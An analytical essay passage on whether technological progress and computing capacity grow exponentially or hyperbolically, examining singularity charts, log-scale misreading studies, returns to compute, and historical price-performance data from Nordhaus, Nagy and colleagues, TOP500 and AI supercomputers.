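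People's lists cover all the scales partly because change really has accelerated, and the critic at Technology Liberation Front grants that human technology changes faster than biological evolution. People also know and care more about recent events. To illustrate this, he imagines drawing the chart in 1906. The first three columns below follow his list, and the last two compare each gap with the time before 1906 and before 2006.

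| Event | Years before 1906 | Years to next event | Gap as share of time before 1906 | Gap as share of time before 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | 450 | 250 | 56% | 45% |
| Steam engine | 200 | 100 | 50% | 33% |
| Railroad | 100 | 30 | 30% | 15% |
| Telegraph | 70 | 40 | 57% | 24% |
| Telephone | 30 | 18 | 60% | 14% |

The sixth event on his list, radio, was 12 years old in 1906. Each gap between events is about half the time then left until 1906. On a log-log plot, a line from the first point to the last has a slope of 0.97, almost exactly the diagonal, and suggests a singularity in 1906. When the same inventions are counted back from 2006, the slope is 1.82. A chart-maker in 2006 can restore the diagonal by adding the computer and the Web and leaving out some of the older inventions. The critic points out that Kurzweil combines the telephone, electricity and radio into one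 event. Plotted as three events about 15 years apart, they would fall well below the line.

Kurzweil anticipated the objection that the trend depends on which events he selected. He combined fifteen lists of events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same trend with more scatter. He also shows a version in which Modis merged similar events into 28 milestones. Using many lists removes the quirks of individual authors, but it can't remove a bias they share because they were all looking back from about the same date.

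The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern and raised the same doubt about it. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), he describes human history as a series of major developments, each half as far from a point around 2040 as the one before. The series begins about 40,000 years (2^9 lifetimes) before that point, when modern humans began to spread from Africa. He allows each date an error of a little over 10 percent. But he then suggests that people's memories and history books may devote equal space to periods that grow exponentially longer further into the past. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he asks whether the whole impression of convergence is a by-product of this habit.

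His suggestion can be charted using a history book that gives one chapter to the last 40 years, one to the 80 years before that and one to the 160 before those. If each chapter has one main event, those events will fall near the diagonal, even if equally important things happened at a constant rate throughout.

Modis came to a similar view of the milestones he had compiled. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he recalls being told that he should have counted Facebook as a milestone as important as the Internet, and wonders whether people a thousand years from now will have heard of either. He argues that fading memory "by itself would suffice" to explain the exponential pattern. Even if he is right, there may also have been acceleration. Distinguishing it from the effect of fading memory requires a measure that doesn't depend on what later generations remember.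 Computing capacity is such a measure, since the speed and price of an old machine can be looked up.

### What each chart hides

Linear axes hide early growth. In the 40-year example, suppose the quantity had stayed at 1 for the first ten years, then doubled twice as often as usual for the next ten to catch up. The curve would have stayed within 0.2 millimetres of the bottom of the chart for all twenty years, and it would have looked the same as steady doubling. Changes in the growth rate are therefore hard to see on a linear chart of computing capacity, except near its right-hand edge.

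On a semi-log plot, the ten-year halt would be a flat stretch covering a quarter of the time axis. The plot hides differences in amount, because every doubling takes up one centimetre, even though the first adds one unit and the last adds 524,288. A forecast line that misses the final value by a factor of two ends only a centimetre from the right place, although the error may be larger than everything the quantity gained in its first 38 years.

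Early flattening is also hard to see on a logarithmic scale. The standard S-curve, called the logistic, falls below its original exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At Modis's limit of 13 percent, the curve is 13 percent below the exponential, which is a gap of 2 millimetres on the 20-centimetre semi-log plot. Ordinary scatter in the data could easily hide a gap that small. When the quantity has reached half its ceiling and can double only once more, the gap is still just one centimetre.

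People looking for the bend in a curve can also predict it too early. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves in early 2026 to a trend in AI capabilities charted by the research organisation METR. The team predicted that the trend would flatten, but the next model released exceeded the forecast. The essay also cites solar power, where official forecasters predicted year after year that growth would level out, but it continued at the same rate.

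## How readers misjudge each scale, and what extra computing power buys

A correctly drawn chart can still mislead people who misread its axes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people read growth, and during the COVID-19 epidemic they could use real curves. The experiments used epidemics, animal populations and invented series rather than computers, but the curves have the same shapes.

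### Guessing how a curve continues

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend an exponentially growing series. Ninety percent gave answers below half the correct value. A follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, sums up the 1975 results in a simple model. If the true series is y = e^(bx), people continue it as though each step multiplied it by αe^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. If a series doubles at every step, someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.2 extends it as though it grew only 15 percent per step. After ten steps they expect it to have quadrupled, but it has grown 1,024-fold. As the title says, seeing more data points doesn't improve people's estimates.

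*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) found that people made much smaller errors when growth was shown as a falling series instead of a rising one, in both tables and graphs. Even so, only about a quarter of those who saw falling numbers did as well as the statistical norm. Computing progress can be shown either way, because calculations per dollar double whenever the price of a calculation halves. If the result carries over to computing, a chart of falling prices would mislead fewer people than a chart of rising capacity.

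People also perceive exponential growth they have already lived through as nearly linear. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a March 2020 experiment in which participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent.

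A logarithmic axis should help readers judge exponential growth, because it turns the curve into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated noisy exponential growth whether they pointed to a position or named a number. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, a 2021 experiment with 122 participants, found that people underestimated growth on linear axes. On logarithmic axes, their forecasts for growth of around 31 percent came close to the true values, and changing the range of the vertical axis made no difference.

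Other experiments found no such benefit. Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, showed 403 people an outbreak in an imaginary country that grew exactly exponentially for 25 days, and asked them to forecast up to ten days ahead. Across both scales, 72 percent of the forecasts were too low. In an earlier study, where 266 people saw real case counts from four countries, 77 percent of the forecasts were too low. In both studies, the average error was larger on logarithmic axes in an analysis the researchers chose after seeing the data, but the tests they had registered in advance showed no significant difference. The logarithmic axis made overestimates more common with the real data but less common with the imaginary country.

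People underestimate exponential growth on both linear and logarithmic scales, and it is unclear which scale produces better forecasts. Part of the disagreement may come from how people read the axis labels. Extending a straight line by eye is easy, but reading a number off a logarithmic axis is a separate skill. The point halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 on that axis is about 31,600, and someone who reads it as 55,000 will be wrong even if they drew the line perfectly. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) used charts with extra tick marks between the labels, and describes these marks as especially important on the logarithmic scale.

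### Reading amounts off a logarithmic axis

Readers do worse with logarithmic axes when the question is about amounts. For *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a graph of the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths, with 987 seeing a linear axis and 1,087 a logarithmic one. They then asked whether deaths had increased more in the week to April 6 or in the week after it. Their summary of the experiment, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, reports that 84 percent of the linear group and 41 percent of the logarithmic group answered correctly.

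Random guessing would have done better than 41 percent, so the logarithmic axis led people toward the wrong answer. More people died in the later week, but the logarithmic curve was less steep there because the relative growth rate had fallen. Anyone who reads steepness as the number of deaths added will choose the wrong week. Romano and colleagues also asked a similar question about an invented infection. Their regression implies that about 92 percent answered correctly with the linear axis and only 10 percent with the logarithmic one.

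Readers can make the same mistake with computing. Suppose total installed capacity rises from 100 units to 200 in two years, then to 350 in the next two. The semi-log line bends downwards because growth has slowed from 100 percent to 75 percent. A reader could take the bend to mean that the industry is installing less than before, although the amount added has increased from 100 units to 150.

Both groups also forecast the death toll a week ahead, which turned out to be 54,256. The linear group's average forecast was 63,429 and the logarithmic group's was 71,250. Both were too high, the opposite of the usual error, because the epidemic was already slowing. Romano and colleagues suggest that the larger number at the top of the logarithmic axis raised that group's forecasts. Even with the linear axis, the regressions imply that only 41 percent of people made an accurate forecast, compared with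 30 percent with the logarithmic axis.

A reader commenting on the summary objected that every question was about change over a single week, which is easy to judge on a linear chart. People with a logarithmic chart might do better at judging whether transmission had slowed, or at forecasting four weeks ahead. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out. The objection is relevant to the singularity dispute because that dispute is about whether the growth rate is rising, which a logarithmic chart shows directly.

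Scientists make similar mistakes. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America about graphs with either two linear axes or two logarithmic ones. Of the 988 responses, 623 were complete. On the overall measure, 93 percent of respondents interpreted the linear graphs correctly, compared with 56 percent for the log-log graphs. An earlier analysis, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2017), reports the errors by type. Nearly everyone could tell on either scale whether an animal population rose or fell with distance from the edge of a habitat. When asked whether the change was speeding up, steady or slowing down, 91 percent answered correctly on the linear scale and 30 percent on the logarithmic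 one.

These results apply most directly to log-log charts such as Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity". Duncan Menge explains in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!* that the team left out semi-log graphs to keep the survey manageable. He also recalls that a journal rejected an earlier version partly because a referee misread the paper's logarithmic axes, mistaking distances of 1 to 100 metres for distances of up to 10^100 metres.

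The scale can also slightly change how alarming a trend seems. In another study with 891 people, Ryan and Evers estimated that logarithmic axes lowered ratings of growth by 0.31 points and of danger by 0.17 points, on seven-point scales. Sevi and colleagues, in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support for Confinement*, found no effect of the scale on policy support among 2,500 Canadians.

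### Whether instruction helps

In the study with the imaginary country, the average error was 1,585 cases smaller for each extra correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test. Switching to a logarithmic axis made the error only 901 cases larger, so a reader's skill with numbers mattered more than the choice of axis. The preprint of the same research, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, reports that education reduces the effects of logarithmic axes but doesn't eliminate them.

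In *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, people from the humanities and the formal sciences took a short lesson on reading graphs of exponential growth. The two groups had performed alike before the lesson, but those with more mathematical education learned more from it. Either scale could still mislead readers when it didn't suit the context.

Experience and confidence are poor guides to how well a reader understands a scale. Menge found no difference in understanding between ecologists of different ages or career stages, and no relationship between their stated confidence and how well they did. In the American COVID-19 experiment, the two groups were about equally confident, although one gave far more wrong answers.

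### Does each doubling buy the same improvement?

The choice of scale also depends on what people want computing capacity for. One argument holds that the straight line on a semi-log plot is the truer picture, because a computer twice as fast is only a little more useful. If every doubling of speed adds an equal step of usefulness, then usefulness is proportional to the logarithm of speed. With a two-year doubling time, usefulness rises one step every two years. A linear chart then shows a surge in the number of calculations, but users notice only steady progress. On this view, progress speeds up only if the semi-log line bends upwards.

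The argument leaves room for a threshold. If machine intelligence requires a certain amount of computation, steady steps will still reach it.

Felten defends a version of this argument in the second post of his series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He points out that computing power has improved about ten-billion-fold without making anyone ten billion times happier. People value computing for its effects on things like health, where he thinks each doubling brings sharply diminishing returns.

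His main example is chess. Programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from results, rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while both the underlying computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. Felten then asks what would happen if designing better machines were like chess. The rate at which intelligence I improves would be proportional to its logarithm:

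dI/dt = k log I

Intelligence would then grow roughly as t log t, only slightly faster than linearly. The relative growth rate, k(log I)/I, would fall towards zero. Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he finds it "very plausible" and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

Some uses of computing grow in proportion to the amount available. If a program needs one computer, twice as many computers can run twice as many copies. An organisation that can run a thousand copies today could run about a million after ten doublings of its total installed capacity, and the last doubling would add half of them. Ord describes models in which AI systems' total labour equals the amount of computation times how efficiently they use it. A linear axis suits these uses because it shows the amount of computing directly, although the apparent knee in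 the curve still depends on the range plotted.

More copies don't necessarily produce proportionally more results. In the economic models Ord draws on, researchers duplicate each other's work, so output depends on their number raised to a power of at most 1. If the power is one half, a 1,024-fold increase in capacity gives 32 times the output, whereas the logarithmic view would give ten equal steps. If capacity doubles every two years, output then doubles every four. Diminishing returns of this kind make growth slower, but it is still exponential. Growth becomes linear only if output rises with the logarithm of capacity.

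### The chess example on another measure

Felten calls the Elo rating "the natural measure of chess-playing skill". Ord points out that the rating is already a logarithm. The underlying model gives each player a strength, and the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The rating is the logarithm of that strength, apart from some constants. With the usual constants, 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in strength and about 120 points to a factor of two. Felten's own figure is consistent with this: a 100-point lead multiplies the odds by 1.78, which means winning 64 percent of the time.

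Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every ten years. Leaving draws aside, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won levels off. All three columns describe the same games, so Ord doubts whether progress in computer chess is best described as linear or exponential.

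This weakens Felten's argument but doesn't reverse it. If computing capacity doubles every 18 months, the program in the table gains 60 points per doubling, which multiplies its strength by 1.41. Its strength therefore grows as the square root of capacity, even if we attribute all of the progress to hardware rather than algorithms. If machine design followed that pattern, the returns exponent would be one half and intelligence would grow as the square of time. That is much faster than Felten's "barely more than linear" but slower than exponential. An explosion would need more than 120 points per doubling, which would put the exponent above 1. Nobody has shown that either the rating or the underlying strength measures the ability to design machines.

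Doubling computing capacity has a clear meaning, because two identical machines perform twice as many calculations as one. There is no comparable way to add up skill or intelligence, so any claim that they grow exponentially depends on the scale someone has chosen for them.

### What survives a change to logarithms

Some features of growth, such as a singularity, can remain when the measure changes. If a quantity A goes to infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too, because log A grows without limit whenever A does. For example, the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − kt) and its logarithm, −log(1 − kt), both become infinite at t = 1/k. Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without limit whenever the other does, so a singularity in one is also a singularity in the other.

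Growth can be super-exponential on one measure but not on another. The double exponential exp(exp(kt) − 1) outgrows every ordinary exponential, but its logarithm, exp(kt) − 1, grows only exponentially. In Ord's example, monthly growth rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, which is super-exponential on the original measure but slower than exponential on a logarithmic one. A claim that AI capability is growing "faster than exponentially" therefore means little without a reason to prefer the measure used.

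A logarithmic measure also makes a singularity harder to see coming. One day before it becomes infinite, a hyperbola that starts at 1 with a two-year doubling time has reached about 1,050, but its natural logarithm is only about 7.

### Singularities made by the measure

Some measures go to infinity when nothing remarkable happens. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose a system gets 90 percent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. It fails once in every 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five years and once in 100 after nine. After t years, the average number of tasks between failures is 100/(10 − t), a hyperbola with a singularity at year 10, when the system stops failing and the average becomes infinite. Over the same period, the share of tasks it gets right rises in a straight line from 90 to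 100 percent.

The two measures aren't similar in Ord's sense, because the share of correct answers can't grow without limit. He describes this case using a distinction from physics between a *coordinate singularity*, which comes from the way someone measures a thing, and an *essential singularity*, which remains under any choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from his coordinates.

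Ord applies the same caution to METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a human would take. It has grown exponentially in recent years, or perhaps faster. Because it behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task METR tests, however long the task. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less computation.

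Even unlimited computational efficiency might not make a system good at everything. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has relied on training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On problems without such a check, performance might level off however much computation is available.

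## Testing whether computing capacity grows exponentially or faster

The first step in testing a chart of computing capacity is to establish which quantity it shows. Speed per machine, computation per dollar and total installed capacity can follow different growth laws, and a series that switches from one to another can show a bend that appears in neither quantity's own curve. The series also needs a consistent measure of speed and, if it involves money, prices corrected for inflation.

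The next step is to calculate doubling times in successive windows. If a quantity grows from Q₁ to Q₂ in T years, its average doubling time is

T × log 2 / log(Q₂/Q₁)

The doubling time of computing capacity stays about the same from one time window to the next if growth is exponential, and keeps shrinking if growth is faster. Measurement errors affect the calculated doubling time more in short windows. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, but each measurement can be 20 percent too high or too low. The doubling time calculated over five years could then be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.6 years, and over ten years from 1.8 to 2.3.

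The same windows also give relative growth rates, which can go on a log-log plot against the size of the quantity. Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the relative growth rate is kA^(r − 1), so

log(relative growth rate) = log k + (r − 1) log A

An exponential gives a flat line, and a hyperbola gives a rising line with slope r − 1. A double exponential rises at first but gradually flattens, because its relative growth rate increases only with the logarithm of its size. This plot doesn't require choosing a date t* first, but growth rates are much noisier than the quantity, and a window in which the quantity fell can't be shown because its growth rate is negative and the axis is logarithmic.

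After that, the tester fits each rival law to the whole series. A law with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, usually fits better even if it is wrong, so the comparison needs a penalty. A common one is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = log(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × log(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the data are under the fitted law. A lower score is better, and with 50 data points, an extra parameter lowers the score only if it makes the data more than about seven times as likely.

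Finally, it helps to fit each law to all but the latest data and see which one best predicts the data left out, because curves that nearly coincide over the fitted period can separate soon afterwards.

### Doubling times since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the computers of 2006. His baseline was the speed of hand calculation, roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds. By 2006, computers were about two trillion times faster, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

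Nordhaus gives growth rates between the median devices of successive periods. They convert into the following doubling times.

| Interval between median devices | Speed per machine (years to double) | Computation per dollar (years to double) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation to late 19th century | 11 | 18 |
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 29 | 63 |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 3.6 | 13 |
| 1940s to 1950s | 1.5 | 1.8 |
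| 1950s to 1960s | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1960s to 1970s | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1970s to 1980s | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 1980s to 1990s | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The doubling times shrink sharply around the Second World War, then lengthen, shrink and lengthen again. A statistical test identified 1944 as the most likely break in the trend, although the data could not clearly distinguish it from nearby years. Nordhaus found a second acceleration from 1985.

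The 8.8-year doubling time for speed in the 1980s probably comes from a change in the kind of machine. The median device of that decade had only half as much fast memory as the median device of the 1970s, which suggests that the sample had shifted towards smaller, cheaper computers. Computation per dollar kept doubling every 2.4 years, so looking only at speed would give the false impression that computing had almost stalled.

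Plotting these growth rates against size on logarithmic axes, with each rate at the midpoint of its interval, gives a slope of about 0.08 for speed and 0.12 for computation per dollar. Taken at face value, these slopes imply returns exponents of 1.08 and 1.12, and therefore hyperbolic growth. But nearly all the evidence for an exponent above 1 comes from before the war. Without the three earliest intervals, the slopes are −0.01 and 0.03, which six noisy points can't distinguish from zero.

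The early data are also the weakest. Of Nordhaus's 32 technologies from before 1940, only 12 had prices and speeds that he considered reasonably reliable, and estimates of the same machine's performance could differ by a factor of three. Early calculators mostly just added, so he rated them on addition and treated multiplication as repeated addition. Speed also depended on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user averaged 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator averaged 120.

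His main measure of speed switches from addition time to broader tests in about 1944, the same year as the break. A bad join between the two measures could shift the level of the series and change the size of the jump, but it could not have produced the next two decades of growth at 40 percent or more a year. The wartime acceleration is therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Six series and four growth laws

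Four researchers at the Santa Fe Institute carried out the most thorough test of the exponential. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had published in 2006. The data cover three tasks, each measured by performance alone and by performance per dollar, which makes six series:

- storage, as the amount of information per unit of volume or per dollar, from punch cards to optical discs
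- bandwidth, as kilobits per second through a cable, or the same figure per kilometre and per dollar
- computation, as millions of instructions per second (MIPS) or MIPS per dollar, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits

Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to each series on a semi-log plot, which assumes a constant growth rate. Nagy and colleagues found that the points departed from those lines in a pattern. They therefore used a more flexible formula for the performance y at time t:

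y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The parameters α and β set the starting level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula approaches the exponential e^(α + βt). Differentiating it gives

dy/dt = βy^(1 − λ)

so the returns exponent r is 1 − λ. A negative λ therefore means hyperbolic growth, a positive one means slower than exponential growth, and the data can choose between them.

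They also allowed for errors that persist. If a machine lies above the trend, machines from nearby years probably do too, so ten neighbouring points carry less information than ten independent ones. In their model, the correlation between two errors falls exponentially with the number of years between them.

The estimate of λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series. In this formula, a negative λ means that the doubling time falls by a constant amount each year, equal to 0.693 times the size of λ. If λ is −0.1, for example, the doubling time shrinks by about 25 days a year, and a two-year doubling time reaches zero after 29 years. The formula gives a singularity at that point, when t = −(α + 1/λ)/β.

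Nagy and colleagues calculated such a date and its standard error for every series, and concluded that the uncertainties were "much too large to enable any meaningful timing". A small error in λ changes the forecast greatly. If the true λ could be anything from −0.13 to −0.07, a quantity that now doubles every two years could become infinite in anywhere from 22 to 41 years.

Fitted singularity dates also change as new data are added. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) illustrates this with two hypothetical forecasts. With data up to the year 800, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead, while Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have predicted one only 30 years ahead.

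Other laws besides the hyperbola also curve upwards on a semi-log plot, so rejecting the exponential doesn't establish hyperbolic growth. Nagy and colleagues tried two of them, Kurzweil's double exponential and a two-piece exponential, which grows at one constant rate up to a break and at another after it. They let the fitting procedure choose the year of the break, because Jurvetson had warned them that people who pick segments by eye can make the data seem to support any conclusion they like.

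| Law | Parameters | BIC compared with the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4 | rejected in all six series |
| Two-piece exponential | 6 | better in five series, worse for bandwidth |
| Double exponential | 5 | worse in four series |
| Hyperbola | 5 | – |

(The verdict on the exponential comes from the estimates of λ. A separate test also rejected it in favour of the two-piece exponential in all six series.)

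The three faster laws scored too similarly to rank. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the two-piece exponential would forecast well, since a model that allows one unexplained change of trend gives no reason to rule out another. But a model that forecasts poorly can still describe the past correctly, and Nordhaus's doubling times look much more like one large break than a smooth hyperbola.

In a companion piece, *The singularity as a phase transition*, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) put more weight on the hyperbola. They point out that it fits better than the double exponential "more often than not", and argue that forecasters should take finite-time singularities seriously, as a sign that the growth law will have to change. Four wins out of six is weak support for the hyperbola. If each comparison were a coin toss, the hyperbola would win at least four of the six about a third of the time,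 and the series aren't even independent, because three are the other three divided by cost.

The choice of data may also have made growth look faster than exponential. Following Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues kept only the records, meaning machines better than all earlier ones. Suppose that every storage technology improved at its own constant exponential rate. A newcomer that started behind could take the record only by improving faster than the current holder, so the record's growth rate would rise with each such change, even though no single technology grew faster than exponentially. Real technologies often slow down as they mature, which works in the opposite direction, so it is hard to say how much of the measured acceleration comes from using only records.

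In the paper's appendix, Nagy and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for the hyperbola. An innovation needs many parts and is complete only when the last one is ready. If the parts are fairly independent, the completion date follows one of three standard probability distributions for the largest of many random numbers. They also assume that the cost depends only on the probability F(t) that the innovation is complete by time t, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. These assumptions give a cost of −log F(t) and a performance equal to its reciprocal.

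If the distribution has a latest possible date, then on that date F(t) reaches 1, cost reaches zero and performance becomes infinite. With no latest date, the model gives exponential or slower growth. The singularity therefore comes from assuming a deadline by which the innovation is certain, and nothing in the model explains why computing should have one.

### The dispute over the word "exponential"

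The researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 that the common versions of Moore's law had not held over the preceding decades, and Kurzweil disagreed. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, attributes much of the disagreement to Tuomi using "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil using it loosely.

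Tuomi has the better case if exponential growth means growth at a constant rate. A quantity whose doubling time varies between one and three years doesn't grow that way, and the six series of Nagy and colleagues are inconsistent with a single exponential even after allowing for correlated errors. Kurzweil's double exponential doesn't have a constant growth rate either. But Tuomi's point does little to weaken forecasts based on the long-term average. Computation became trillions of times cheaper between hand calculation and 2006, and a forecaster in 1950 who assumed a steady two-year doubling would have been far closer than one who expected the pace of the 1920s to return.

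Tuomi's objection could count for or against a singularity. If growth was never strictly exponential, the doubling time could later shrink or lengthen, and its past average does not show which.

### Testing the laws on later data

The researchers compared the 2011 fits using the same data they had fitted, and Nagy and colleagues warned that such fits are unreliable. An older estimate allows a rough test on later data. In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the Microsoft computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) estimated that performance per dollar doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. He thought that progress "seems to be accelerating".

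Under a hyperbola, the doubling time falls along a straight line. If we place each of Gray's figures at the middle of its era, the doubling time falls from 7 years in 1925 to 2.3 in 1970. The line through those two points reaches zero in 1992, when performance per dollar was still doubling once a year. Under a double exponential, the doubling time falls by a constant percentage each year. The same two points then give 1.3 years for 1992, which is close to Gray's figure of one year.

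The next test uses 1970 and 1992 to forecast the early 2000s. MIRI extended Koh and Magee's series on MIPS per dollar to 2014, and AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* calculates that MIPS per dollar in this series grew by 77 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. At that rate, it doubled every 1.2 years. The midpoint of the period is 2007.

The forecasts depend heavily on Gray's last figure. Elsewhere in the lecture, Gray attributes an improvement of 60 percent a year since 1985 to hardware and another 40 percent to software. At that rate, hardware performance alone would double about every 18 months, and MIPS per dollar measures hardware.

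| Doubling time assumed for 1992 | Hyperbola's forecast for 2007 | Double exponential's forecast for 2007 | Measured, 2000–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 years | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 18 months | 1.0 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Both laws predict far too much acceleration with the one-year figure but do well with 18 months, in which case the hyperbola would put the singularity in about 2033. Whether the laws appear successful therefore depends on a six-month difference in one estimate.

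Estimates of long-term growth in computing per dollar differ by about as much as the acceleration in dispute. According to AI Impacts, MIPS per dollar grew by a factor of 10^14.2 between 1940 and 2014, which is a doubling every 1.6 years. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. If that is a logarithmic rate, as in his earlier paper, computation per dollar doubled every 1.3 years. These doubling times differ by 0.3 years, while the acceleration in dispute is a drop of 0.4 years, from the long-term average of 1.6 to the 1.2 measured after 2000. Combining early figures from one source with late figures from another could therefore create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

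### Whether the acceleration has continued

Recent analyses described in the forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* suggest slower growth, with computation per dollar doubling about every two to three years. Even the milder hyperbola in the table, which has a singularity in 2033, implies a doubling time of about six months by 2020, and the double exponential implies about ten months. If the recent estimates are right, both laws fail this test.

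The post itself argues that these estimates are poor guides to the future. It extends Kurzweil's plot of twentieth-century price-performance to 2023 and reports a continuous, consistent trend since 1900. But a plot that long can't show whether growth was slow in the last few years. From 2014 to 2023, computation per dollar would have grown about 180 times if it doubled every 1.2 years, and only about 12 times if it doubled every 2.5 years. On a chart 20 centimetres tall that covers twenty factors of ten, those two results would be 1.2 centimetres apart, no more than the ordinary scatter among machines.

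Part of the slowdown may come from a change of measure, because the recent estimates use different hardware and benchmarks from the older series. If so, the long plot would also be an unreliable guide to the growth rate, since it combines the same kinds of machine.

Growth in supercomputer speed slowed as well. The TOP500 list ranks the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit results on a standard test. Their combined speed rose from about half a petaflop (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second) in November 2003 to 250 petaflops ten years later, a doubling every 1.1 years. By November 2023 it had reached about 7,000 petaflops, a doubling every 2.1 years over the second decade. The doubling time nearly doubled, so these data don't show the acceleration that Nagy and colleagues found.

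However, the list leaves out many of the machines companies have built for AI, because their owners don't need to submit results. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled a separate dataset for 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. That is faster than the TOP500 grew in either decade, so a chart that followed the TOP500 until 2019 and AI supercomputers afterwards would bend sharply upwards.

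The TOP500 and AI series measure different things. The TOP500 total adds up the speeds of 500 machines in high-precision arithmetic, while AI systems do much of their work at lower precision, where the same chip can perform more operations a second. A fair comparison would use the same kind of arithmetic and the same rule for including machines. Within the AI series, a doubling time of nine months over six years shows rapid growth, but growth was faster than exponential only if the doubling time shrank during those years.

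### Separating spending from computation per dollar

The computation a buyer gets is the money spent multiplied by the computation per dollar, so the growth rates of these two factors, in doublings per year, add up to the growth rate of computation. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, while performance doubled every nine months, or 1.33 times a year. The remaining third of a doubling a year came from computation per dollar, which therefore doubled about every three years. Counted in doublings, three quarters of the growth in performance came from higher spending on each machine.

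A doubling time of three years is at the slow end of recent estimates for price-performance and about twice the average since 1940. The fastest-growing series in current computing therefore shows that buyers increased their budgets much faster than the hardware improved, and it gives no evidence that engineering progress has sped up.

Rising budgets can also make a semi-log plot curve upwards. Suppose that computation per dollar doubles every three years throughout, while spending stays flat for six years, doubles every three years for the next six, and then doubles every year.

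| Year | Computation per dollar | Annual spending | Computation bought per year | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 years |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 1.5 years |
| 18 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 | 9 months |

The doubling time halves from each stage to the next, and someone who saw only the fourth column could easily mistake the growth for a runaway process. On the log-log plot of growth rate against size, the slope is 0.33 and then 0.17, which would suggest a returns exponent of about 1.2 or 1.3. Extending the last two doubling times in a straight line gives a singularity in year 21.

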